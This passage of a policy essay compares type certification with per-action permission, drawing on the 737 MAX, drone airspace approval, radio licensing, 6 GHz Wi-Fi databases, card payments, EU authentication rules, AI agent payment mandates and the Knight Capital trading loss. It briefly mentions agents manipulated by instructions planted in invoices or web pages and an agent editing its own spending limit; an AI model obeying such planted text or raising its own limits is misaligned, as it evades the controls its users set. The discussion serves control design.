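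### Changes that reopen the certificate

Manufacturers alter designs after approval, and AI developers alter their models much more often. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a change is *minor* if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. The FAA can agree on a method for approving minor changes before it sees any data on them. Every other change is *major*, and the applicant must show that the new parts and everything they affect meet the rules. A company that alters somebody else's design needs a supplemental type certificate, which consists of the original certificate plus the approved change.

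A manufacturer needs a new type certificate only when a change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate practically the whole aircraft again. Manufacturers can therefore update a design for decades by amending its existing certificate.

When an applicant amends an aircraft's type certificate, the change and the areas it affects must by default meet today's safety rules, not just the older ones listed in the certificate. The applicant can use older rules if the FAA finds that the change is not *significant*, or for affected parts where the newer rule would add little safety or be impractical. The FAA must consider all relevant earlier changes when it judges significance, so a manufacturer can't easily avoid the newer rules by redesigning an aircraft in small steps. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't keep the aircraft's general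 configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

That last criterion is a sensible one, but it works only if somebody notices that an assumption has failed.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 received its type certificate in 1967. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and could act repeatedly. It relied on only one of the MAX's two sensors for the angle at which air met the aircraft.

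Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise and counter it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator without reproducing the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some FAA staff who should have known about the change did not. The pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

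False sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

Neither airline operated under the American dispatch rules, but those rules would not have exposed the problem. A dispatcher checks the weather, the route and the known faults of an individual aircraft. MCAS did what Boeing had designed it to do, and a dispatcher who confirmed that the aircraft had a valid certificate would have been right. When dispatchers apply the rule that an aircraft must be airworthy, they largely assume that its type was properly certified.

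The Lion Air crash is a partial exception. Mechanics had replaced the sensor the day before, and the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. When MCAS activated on the previous flight, the crew switched off the electric trim and landed, but they recorded only some of the symptoms in the log. A fuller entry might well have kept the aircraft on the ground the next morning. On the Ethiopian flight, the readings went wrong only after take-off, so there was no bad reading to find beforehand. A careful release could at best have caught one faulty sensor, but the main problem was a design that let a single faulty sensor trigger MCAS.

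This is awkward for Salfeld-Nebgen's proposal to govern actions rather than the agent. An independent source asked to vouch for the aircraft would have truthfully confirmed that its design was approved, and every flight would have passed. A mistaken certificate also affects far more flights than a mistaken release, which endangers only one. The wrong assumptions about MCAS affected all of the nearly 400 MAX aircraft in service when regulators grounded them in March 2019.

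It also mattered who did the certifying. The early British and American rules both let a manufacturer's employees do some inspections, and by the time of the MAX the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing staff. Investigators for the US House transportation committee criticised this conflict of interest in 2020. Clark and Wilson wanted to prevent a similar conflict when they barred the certifier of a procedure from running it.

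The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after a new assessment of the design. It also required a sensor test and a test flight for each grounded aircraft. The new software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The repair therefore included an authorization step inside the aircraft, because the software checks a second sensor before MCAS can move the tail. Approving each flight had been too coarse a check, because the dangerous actions happened during the flight.

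Congress also amended the U.S. Code. If a system acts on critical flight controls without a pilot's command, applicants must now disclose how it works and how it can fail, and the flight manuals must describe it. Manufacturers must also report anything they later discover that would materially change what they told the FAA. These provisions should make bad assumptions easier to find, though an assumption that nobody thinks to question can still go undetected.

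### Drones and permission from a machine

American rules for small commercial drones are almost the reverse of those for airliners. Since 2016, a pilot has been able to fly a drone under 55 pounds that has no type or airworthiness certificate. The pilot needs a licence and must check the drone before flying. Near many airports, the pilot also needs permission to enter controlled airspace.

At first, FAA staff handled these requests, and an answer could take up to 90 days. In November 2017, the agency began testing an automated system, the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC), and in April 2018 it began expanding the system nationwide.

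Suppose a surveyor wants to photograph a roof near an airport with a drone on Tuesday at ten, from a height of 150 feet. The surveyor enters the place, time and height in an app from a company that the FAA has approved to handle such requests. The app looks up the roof on an FAA map that divides the airspace into cells, each with a maximum height, and checks for temporary restrictions. If the limit in that cell is 200 feet and no temporary restriction applies, permission arrives within seconds. If the surveyor asks for 300 feet, the request goes to a human at the FAA.

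The difficult judgement was how high a drone could fly in each cell of the map without getting in the way of aircraft. Once air traffic staff had decided that, a program could answer the remaining questions. This is a good reason not to assume that permission for each action must be slow.

LAANC does not check the drone's battery or the wind over the roof, which remain the pilot's job, and it does not keep drones apart from one another. It also has no enforcement point, so the surveyor can take off without asking, deterred only by the prospect of a penalty. DJI, the largest drone maker, used to include software that kept its drones out of some restricted zones, but in January 2025 it replaced most of those blocks in the United States with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

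### How radio dropped permission for each station

The British flying regulations of 1919 also required a licence from the Postmaster-General to install or work a wireless set in an aircraft, according to The London Gazette. American law had required licences for transmitting stations since the Radio Act of 1912, and each licence specified the station's location, wavelengths and hours of work.

These details mattered because a transmitter does harm by interfering with other people's reception, which depends on where it is and who is listening nearby. A perfectly built transmitter can be harmless on a farm but a nuisance beside a harbour, so, as with the forty chairs, no test done in advance can show whether it will cause harm.

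But the location matters much less if the transmitter is weak enough. In 1938 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, allowed very weak devices such as wireless record players to operate without a licence. It limited the signal to 15 microvolts per metre at a distance, in feet, of 157,000 divided by the frequency in kilohertz, which is 157 feet at 1,000 kilohertz. Beyond that distance the signal was so faint that the device would rarely cause interference, wherever the owner put it.

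In 1985 the FCC went further and allowed transmitters of up to one watt in three bands, provided they spread their signals over a wide range of frequencies. Wi-Fi later developed in one of those bands. The maker must get the equipment approved, and then anyone can buy and use it without individual permission. On the whole, this use of type approval has been a great success.

It could work because the approved design limits the harm that any single unit can do, so the regulator doesn't have to predict what owners will use their routers for. In return, owners have to tolerate interference from others, which means a household can't get a guaranteed clear channel this way. They must also stop transmitting if they cause harmful interference to a licensed service.

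The number of users also made individual licensing impractical. Citizens band radio, the short-range service popular with truck drivers, required individual licences long after they had stopped doing much good. In January 1977, at the height of the craze, the FCC received nearly a million applications. It could hardly examine each one, and many people never applied. In 1983 the FCC ended individual licensing for the service but kept its rules on equipment and conduct. Little was lost, because applications had been approved with so little scrutiny. The failure of a check is a weaker reason to drop it than the harmlessness of the equipment, which was the reason for low-power devices.

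### Why permission returned at 6 GHz

In 2020, the FCC opened the 6 GHz band (5.925 to 7.125 GHz) to unlicensed equipment to give Wi-Fi more room. Power companies, railways, telephone companies and emergency services were already using the band for microwave links between towers. These links use narrow beams, and a strong router in the wrong place could interfere with a receiver.

The FCC's rules now allow several kinds of equipment, of which these three illustrate the trade-off:

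| Equipment | Maximum radiated power | Maximum per megahertz | Where it may work | Must ask a database? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low power | 25 milliwatts | 0.3 milliwatts | Indoors and outdoors | No |
| Low-power indoor | 1 watt | 3.2 milliwatts | Indoors only | No |
| Standard power | 4 watts | 200 milliwatts | Indoors and outdoors, in two parts of the band | Yes |

The limit per megahertz often matters more than the total. On a channel 20 megahertz wide, an indoor router can use about 63 milliwatts and a standard-power one can use 4 watts, 63 times as much.

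Approval is enough for the indoor router because walls absorb part of its signal. But the approval is sound only if the router stays indoors, so the FCC requires a design that discourages outdoor use. An indoor access point must run on wired power, have a built-in antenna, and not have a weatherproof case. Someone could still put one on a roof, but it would be inconvenient.

The utilities and AT&T did not think approval was enough even indoors, and challenged the FCC in court. They argued that millions of uncoordinated routers would endanger links that carry emergency traffic. The FCC considered the risk insignificant rather than zero, and a federal appeals court largely upheld its decision in December 2021. The dispute was about how much harm a type approval may leave uncontrolled, which engineering alone could not settle.

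A standard-power access point can do more damage, so it needs an approved design and also permission for its location. It obtains the permission from an *automated frequency coordination* system, a database service that the FCC has tested and approved. The exchange works as follows:

1. The access point determines its location and how uncertain that location is. It sends these to the database with its antenna height, serial number and FCC approval number.
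2. The database looks up the licensed microwave receivers nearby and calculates how much of the signal would reach them.
3. For each frequency, it finds the highest power at which the predicted interference stays below a quarter of the receiver's own background noise.
4. It returns a list of available frequencies and power levels, and the access point may transmit only within that list.

The access point must repeat this at least once a day. If it fails to reach the database one day, it may keep operating until 11:59 p.m. the next day, when it must stop. An access point that last checked early on Monday could run until late on Wednesday, using information nearly three days old. That allowance is reasonable for microwave towers, which take a long time to plan and build.

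Facts that change faster need to be checked more often. Unlicensed devices that use gaps between television channels also consult a database, and in 2022 the FCC shortened the interval between their checks from a day to an hour. They share those frequencies with licensed wireless microphones, which may be brought in for a concert that evening. Even an hour would be too long for a payment if a colleague could pay the same invoice in the meantime.

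The FCC could instead have required routers to listen for other users. It already did so in parts of the 5 GHz band, where Wi-Fi equipment must listen for radar for sixty seconds before using certain channels and leave within ten seconds of detecting any. In 2009, outdoor networks interfered with the airport weather radar at San Juan, Puerto Rico, and investigators found equipment with radar detection switched off or wrongly set. Listening has a more basic defect at 6 GHz, because the router needs to avoid interfering with receivers, which may not be transmitting. The router can learn of a silent receiver only from a record kept by somebody else.

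So permission returned because people wanted to do something more powerful in a place where others could get hurt, and because automation had made permission easy to request. In 1912 an official had to consider each station, but a database can now process automatic requests from millions of access points, whose owners may not know the requests are being made.

The database can still permit harmful interference. If a microwave operator's licence record has the wrong coordinates, the calculation will protect the wrong location. The FCC also did not require the database to add up the interference from all the access points around one receiver, because it judged the combined risk too small to matter. If that judgement is wrong, the access points could together cause harmful interference even if each kept within its permitted power, and the rule would need an aggregate limit.

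Permission at 6 GHz depends on certification because the database cannot verify that an access point is where it reports to be or that it keeps to the list. The FCC relies on equipment approval for both, including tests that the access point contacts the database and follows the reply. An approved access point must shut off its own transmitter when its permission runs out, whereas a drone pilot can ignore LAANC and take off.

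## Card payments and AI agents that pay

A shop's card terminal, like a standard-power access point, needs both an approved design and permission from a distant computer. The terminal's permission covers a single purchase rather than a day of transmitting. For decades, card companies let shops skip that permission for small purchases. European law still lets payment companies skip a different check if their fraud rates are low enough. These exceptions are probably the closest precedent for letting an AI agent pay small bills unchecked.

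### One purchase with a chip card

Suppose a customer buys a $40 lamp with a chip card. Before any shop could use the terminal, its maker had to obtain type approval from EMVCo, a standards body owned by the card networks. Laboratories tested the electronics that communicate with the card and the software that runs the transaction. The approval cannot show whether someone stole this card an hour ago. The purchase itself works as follows:

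1. The terminal reads the card, and the customer enters a PIN.
2. The terminal sends the card the amount, the currency, the date and a random number.
3. The card combines these with a running count of its own transactions and computes a code, using a secret key shared with the issuer (the customer's bank).
4. The terminal sends the code and the details through the card network to the issuer, which computes the code again and compares the two. The issuer also looks for reports of theft, sufficient funds and unusual spending.
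5. The issuer approves or declines the purchase.

A thief who records the code cannot reuse it, because the next purchase has a new count and a new random number. If someone changes $40 to $400 on the way to the issuer, the codes will differ. But the standard code does not cover the name of the shop, so it protects the amount better than it protects the payee's identity.

The issuer still depends on the terminal's certification to ensure that the customer sees the same amount the card receives. The customer sees the amount only on the terminal's screen, so a rigged terminal could display $40 while sending $400 to the card. The code would still be valid, and the issuer would have no way to detect the mismatch.

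In 2010, researchers at the University of Cambridge found a way to use a stolen card without its PIN, even when the issuer had to approve the purchase. A device between the card and the terminal made the terminal record a correct PIN while the card recorded a purchase by signature. The issuers did not compare the two records. Criminals were using the same method by 2011.

### Floor limits

Before terminals had data connections, a shop assistant had to telephone for permission while the customer waited. Card companies therefore set *floor limits*, amounts below which a shop could accept a card without contacting the issuer. For these purchases, the assistant might only check the card's number against a printed list of stolen cards. Chip cards later automated this process. The card and an approved terminal could complete a purchase below the limit on their own and notify the issuer afterwards.

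Under the chip-card standard, a terminal could check more than the amount of a single purchase. It could add the purchase to the last one it had accepted from the same card, which stopped people from splitting a large purchase in two. It could also send a random selection of small purchases to the issuer, choosing larger ones more often. With a floor limit of $50, for example, a terminal might send 5% of purchases up to $10, with the share rising steadily to 45% just below $50. A $30 purchase, halfway between $10 and $50, would then have a 25% chance of going to the issuer. Federal payment offices also sampled small invoices, but the sampled card purchases were checked before the sale went through.

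In many countries the card networks have since cut the floor limit to zero for ordinary shops. Theft was one reason, but the main one was that a check that once required a phone call now takes a second or two and costs very little.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a payment is bad, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of bad payments that the check catches, and *c* the cost of checking.

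expected cost without the check = p × L

expected cost with the check = c + p × (1 − d) × L

The check is worthwhile when the second figure is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

p × L × d > c

If one payment in a thousand is bad, the check catches 90% of bad payments, and each check costs $0.05, then checking saves more than it costs only for payments above $0.05 ÷ (0.001 × 0.9), or about $56. The shop should therefore let the $40 lamp through unchecked. If the cost of a check falls to half a cent, the threshold falls to less than $6.

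A check also costs the shop money when it wrongly refuses a good payment. If it refuses 0.5% of good payments and each refusal costs the shop $5, that adds about 2.5 cents to the cost of every check and raises the threshold from $56 to about $83. A cheap check may therefore not be worth running if it raises many false alarms.

The company that pays 3,000 invoices can use the same rule. Suppose its model gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, each error loses the full amount, and a check catches 90% of errors. A clerk's review that costs $4 is then worthwhile only for invoices above about $890, while a program that compares the invoice with the receiving report for $0.05 is worthwhile above about $11. If the company lets the model pay any bill under $200, it can reasonably skip the clerk's review of those bills, but it still gains from running the program on the ones above about $11.

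### Staying below the limit

The calculation assumes *p* is fixed, but thieves can choose how much to spend. Suppose they learn that nobody checks purchases below $56, and one uses a stolen card for twenty purchases of $50. The loss is $1,000, and checking all twenty would have cost $1. If thieves come to make up 2% of the purchases below the limit, the same formula gives a threshold of $2.78. A limit based on last year's fraud can therefore be wrong soon after thieves find out about it.

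A model's accidental errors don't cluster below the limit in this way, so the rule works better for misread totals than for fraudulent suppliers. It also works poorly when someone may have planted instructions for the agent in an invoice.

The usual remedy is a cap on the total since the last check. Many chip cards count the purchases they have approved offline, or add up the amounts, and stop approving more past an upper limit until a terminal reaches the issuer. The thief then gets roughly the value of the cap instead of $1,000. Stock-trading firms also limit totals, largely to limit the damage from errors in their own software.

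A cap on each card does not limit the total a thief can take with a thousand stolen cards. Somebody must also monitor losses across all cards, and European law makes this monitoring a condition of its most generous exemption.

### Europe's rules for confirming a payment

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) generally requires *strong customer authentication* when a customer makes an electronic payment. The customer must prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with their phone and a fingerprint. For online payments, the code this produces must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so it also authorizes that particular payment.

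Suppose a customer orders a €240 chair online. Their phone displays the amount and the shop's name, and they approve with a fingerprint, which generates a code for that payment. If malicious software then changes the payee or raises the amount to €2,400, the code is no longer valid. If the final price is not yet known, as with groceries sold by weight, the customer approves a maximum.

Providers may skip authentication for small payments, within limits on each payment and on the series of payments since the customer last authenticated. The Art of Service's *EU Payment Services Directive (PSD2)*, a summary of the rules, is the source of the contactless figures.

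| Type of payment | Largest exempt payment | Cap since the last authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop | €50 | €150 in total, or five payments |
| Online | €30 | €100 in total, or five payments |

The European Commission worded the online cap to count only *previous* payments. If the provider uses the €100 cap, a thief making €30 purchases gets four through before the fifth requires authentication, because the first three total only €90. The Commission set the online limits lower because the customer is not physically present, which it considered slightly riskier.

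Other exemptions let a customer approve a class of payments in advance. The customer can authenticate once to add a payee to a trusted list, or to set up a series of equal payments to the same payee, and later payments can then go through without a new confirmation.

These rules still applied in December 2026, but the EU was close to replacing the law behind them. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new payment laws on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). Parliament had not yet held its second reading.

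### Skipping the check because fraud is low

A provider can also earn an exemption through its record. If its measured fraud rate is low enough, it may skip strong authentication for online payments that its monitoring system classifies as low risk. Britain has kept a version of this rule in *Exemptions from Strong Customer Authentication*. The EU's thresholds are:

| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
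|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The fraud rate is the share, by value, of online payments of that type that were fraudulent over a rolling 90-day period. Multiplying each limit by its rate gives the expected fraud loss on the largest exempt payment, if that payment is as risky as the average. For cards, the results are 13, 15 and 5 cents. The thresholds therefore roughly follow the cost rule, since a larger possible loss requires a smaller chance of fraud.

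Here measured performance replaces a check on each payment. The law sets in advance how good the record must be and how much freedom a given record allows. I think this is the strongest practical precedent for certification, but it supports something narrower than approving a model once.

To keep the exemption, a provider must keep measuring its fraud rate on real payments and hold it within the limit, so a company that only tested its model on old invoices would not qualify. A provider whose rate exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters loses the exemption for payments of that size. The European Commission also requires a yearly audit of the provider's method, model and fraud rates. An outside auditor must do it in the first year and at least every three years after that.

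A program still examines every payment. It must find no abnormal spending, signs of malware or suspicious location, among other things. If it can't classify the payment as low risk, the provider must authenticate the customer. The issuer can still decline the payment. So a good record removes the need for the customer's confirmation but not for the automatic check.

Banks also remain accountable for payments they let through with fewer checks. Under the EU's 2015 payments directive, a customer whose bank did not require strong authentication bears no loss from an unauthorized payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. A bank that skips this step to save the customer trouble does so at its own risk, so it has a reason to monitor payments well.

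The average fraud rate can still be low when the rate for exempt payments is high. Suppose a provider authenticates 90% of its card payments by value, with a fraud rate of 0.02%, and exempts the other 10%, with a rate of 0.6%. The overall rate is 0.078%, which is under the 0.13% limit, even though the rate for exempt payments is thirty times the rate for authenticated ones. Regulators would need separate figures for the two groups to notice this, and they can request them. The two-quarter rule is also slow, so monitoring of individual payments has to catch new kinds of fraud in the meantime.

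A separate exemption for corporate payments is closer to pure certification. Providers can skip strong customer authentication for payments made through a dedicated business process if the national authority is satisfied that the process is as secure as the law intends. The company with the forty chairs might well pay its suppliers this way. But the authority has judged only how well the process keeps out impostors, and its approval doesn't cover whether suppliers deliver the goods.

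### Mandates for agents

The European scheme assumes that a customer is available to look at a phone, but an agent may buy something while its user is asleep. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers the authentication rules poorly suited to agents that make many payments on a consumer's behalf, because legislators designed the rules for payments that people start. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) gives a business example, in which an agent is told to pay every supplier invoice that matches an approved purchase order.

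Payment companies have responded with *mandates*, signed records of what a user allows an agent to buy. Google introduced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. As Open Banker describes it, an "intent mandate" contains the user's rules and a "cart mandate" confirms a purchase that meets them.

Suppose a user wants an office chair for at most €250 by Friday, and the agent finds one for €240. If the user is present, the agent shows them the basket, which the shop has signed to fix the price, and the user signs it too. If the user is away, the agent can buy the chair under the intent mandate the user signed earlier, provided the basket meets the mandate's conditions.

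The user's signature on a basket authorizes one action. It covers the amount and the shop, as Europe's linked code does, and also the goods. The intent mandate authorizes a class of actions. It fits the European rules less easily, because a user can approve a maximum price in advance but may not know which shop the agent will choose.

Someone or something must also decide whether the basket matches the user's intent. A program can compare €240 with €250 and check the delivery date, but it can't easily judge what counts as "comfortable". If a language model judges that, the user again depends on a model being right. Ashfords recommends turning consent into limits that a system can apply, such as maximum amounts, approved payees, an expiry date and circumstances that require fresh confirmation. Users will have to give up some of the convenience of vague instructions to get this protection.

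The card networks are working on identity as well. According to Open Banker, Mastercard's Know Your Agent scheme verifies and registers agents that start payments, while Visa is extending its use of tokens, which stand in for card numbers, so that a shopper's identity persists across devices. Registration helps a shop distinguish a known agent from an impostor, but a registered agent can still buy the wrong item.

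Freshfields (2026), another law firm, describes a simpler arrangement in which the user loads a fixed sum into an "AI wallet" and the agent spends it without approval for each payment. The balance acts as a cumulative cap, so a manipulated agent with a €200 wallet can lose at most €200. This may be enough for small purchases. Freshfields adds that payment providers can automatically compare an agent's payments with the user's original instructions.

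A cap on total spending is harder to enforce when an agent makes several payments at once. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 a month, has spent $700, and sends two $200 payments at the same moment. If both are checked against the $700 total, both pass and the agent has spent $1,100. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment protocol from their company, ChainIT, that prevents this by reserving the money before it issues permission. The first request raises the committed total to $900, so the second fails.

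ChainIT's protocol also computes a digital fingerprint of each transaction from details such as the payee, the destination account and the amount. A person's approval applies to that fingerprint, so changing the account number requires a new approval. The agent pays without human involvement within its limits, but a request with a new payee or a larger amount goes to a person with the authority to approve it. Blackburn and colleagues point out that payments made by people have the same weakness, for instance when a supplier's account number changes after someone has approved the invoice.

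Much of this technology is new. In *SoK*, a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) classed AP2 in early 2026 as a research proposal without a widely adopted reference implementation. They thought the most mature protocol they examined was one from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, which was already in live use. They also concluded that current agent-payment protocols leave gaps in authorization.

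Even a perfectly enforced mandate would allow some bad payments. Ashfords gives examples of an agent that chooses a fraudulent shop because of manipulated web pages, pays a genuine invoice twice, or pays a bill that matches its order although the company disputes the goods. All of these payments could fall within the agent's limits. Signed evidence from someone who has inspected the goods would help when they are disputed, and signed evidence can also help with actions other than payments.

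### What the British regulator expects

On 24 November 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its expectations for companies that build or use financial agents. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) explains that a company may need FCA "authorisation" once its agent goes beyond giving information to moving money, arranging loans or making investment decisions. This authorisation is a licence for a firm, so it is closer to certification than to permission for a payment.

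A licensed firm and its senior managers remain responsible for the firm's AI systems, even if another company built them. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the firm must be able to show that it understands how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and which controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A vendor's test results alone would hardly meet the requirement on controls, because it concerns what happens while the agent is working.

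Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank needs to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA has left firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by an agent or made from a wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities would follow. In practice, a bank could hardly answer these questions without some form of machine-readable mandate.

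The FCA's guidance on AI applies existing law. *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (LawFuel, 2026), which includes an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes the FCA's long-standing position that it will not introduce rules specific to AI. Instead, the FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), first published in October, gives examples of good and poor practice in the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and resilience. The examples come from the FCA's supervision and from firms' trials. For agents, the FCA wants clear limits that protect consumers, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026).

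More specific requirements may follow. The Mills Review, carried out for the FCA, recommended that consumers be able to give agents limited authority that consumers can revoke and others can verify, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

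Liability is the hardest part to settle. In July 2026 the British government consulted on whether agents' payments require different rules on authentication, consent and liability. Ashfords argues that users would not trust agents if they bore the loss from every payment the system technically permitted, but that making providers pay for every unexpected result could make the service uneconomic. The law on card fraud protects customers against payments they did not authorize, but a customer whose agent used a valid mandate to pay a fake shop may, in law, have authorized the payment.

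## Stock orders and the Knight Capital loss

Trading software can send a thousand stock orders in a second, which makes it the closest older parallel to fast AI agents. Firms test an algorithm, approve it, and then let it act faster than anyone can follow. Even after a firm approves an algorithm, American and European rules require a check on every order before it reaches the market, and a program does the checking.

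### Checks before the market

Investors usually reach a stock exchange through a broker, who is legally responsible for every order sent under the broker's identifier. By 2010, some brokers let fast-trading customers use that identifier to send orders straight to the exchange with no checks on the way, which was known as "naked" access. Some of these brokers relied on their customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

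The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, ended this practice with rule 15c3-5. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) estimates that a faulty algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if the firm took two minutes to notice.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject several kinds of order:

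| Check | What it rejects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Price | An order too far from the market price | A trader wants 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. |
| Size | An unusually large order | A customer who normally buys 1,000 shares orders a million. |
| Duplication | Orders that look like accidental repeats | The same order arrives fifty times in a second. |
| Credit threshold | An order that takes a customer over a total limit | A customer with a $1 million limit has $990,000 of orders open and sends one for $20,000. |
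| Capital threshold | An order that takes the broker's own trading over a total limit | The broker's trading desk has used up its limit for the day. |
| Legal restrictions | An order that the customer may not place | The exchange has halted trading in the stock. |

The broker must count orders towards the credit and capital thresholds when it sends them. The SEC rejected a commenter's proposal to count only completed trades because it thought exposure could build up too quickly. A broker may discount open orders if its records show that few of them lead to trades. If only a tenth usually do, for example, $100 million of open orders might count as $10 million. The broker must keep checking that estimate, since a malfunctioning algorithm may not behave as it did in the past.

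A customer who trades on several exchanges at once could exceed a total limit before the broker has added up the orders. The SEC's solution is for the broker to divide the limit among the exchanges in advance. A customer with a $1 million limit and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the limit at one exchange to make up for an unused amount at another, so the customer can't exceed the total but may be unable to use all of it.

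Only the broker may change the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled them would be "policing itself". A broker can buy its checking software from another company if that company is independent of the customer. It can also transfer some of the legal checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better, but it cannot transfer the price, size, duplication, credit or capital checks. A company should not let an agent edit its own spending limit, because the agent would then be policing itself too.

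The American rule requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply with it, but this certificate does not cover the trading algorithm. When the SEC proposed repealing other market rules in 2026, it planned only conforming amendments to this one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

### Europe tests the algorithm too

European rules also cover the algorithm itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016) requires a firm to test an algorithm, away from its live systems, before using it or substantially updating it. The firm must establish that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways and still works in stressed markets. A person designated by senior managers must then authorize its use. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of stocks the algorithm trades and on the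 price, value and number of its orders.

Passing these tests does not exempt any order from the checks on price, value and volume. The firm must also have an automatic throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on. If the checks block an order, the firm may override them only for that trade and only in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk managers must verify the request, and a designated person must authorize it.

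The Commission exempts algorithms from the testing rules if they only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to carry out the orders. In effect, a person's handling of each order can replace the certificate. Companies hope to do the reverse with agents, using a certificate to replace a person's handling of each action.

ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, applies these rules to machine learning in its non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). It says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

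### 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. Its order router, SMARS, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for different exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the accident back nine years.

In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

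In July 2012, Knight prepared for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. They installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody reviewed the installation, and no written procedure required a review. The setting now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

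Shortly after 8 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that those orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This worsened the problem because those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

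In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to millions of child orders and more than 4 million executions, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

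### Why nothing stopped the orders

Knight installed new code on seven of its eight servers without checking that the eighth had it. The code processed orders correctly where it was installed, so a certificate for it would have been accurate but would not have prevented the accident. Advocates of certification can fairly reply that better procedures would have prevented it. The SEC thought that a simple double-check of the installation could have done so, and that retesting in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter.

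Knight also checked orders in the wrong place. It screened them before they reached the router, and the 212 parent orders were valid. The router was faulty, and nothing compared the orders leaving it with those that had entered. Knight had a cap that kept prices within 9.5% of the best market price, but it did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. A limit on the size of each order would hardly have helped, since executions averaged only about 100 shares. ESMA now tells firms that checking child orders one by one is not enough, and that they must also apply limits to the parent order. Similarly, if a company approves a job for an agent that then divides the work among other agents, it needs to check what those agents do, because the original request may have been harmless.

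Finally, Knight had no effective limit on its total position. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Bucci and Lu's warning about rules that organisations configure but do not enforce applies here.

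Knight's loss is some evidence against trusting a certificate for the market access rule's checks. It is not evidence that the checks themselves don't work, because Knight was breaking the rule at the time. Before the rule took effect, Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012, the chief executive signed the annual certificate believing that the controls complied, although it mistakenly stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply.

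### A limit on the total

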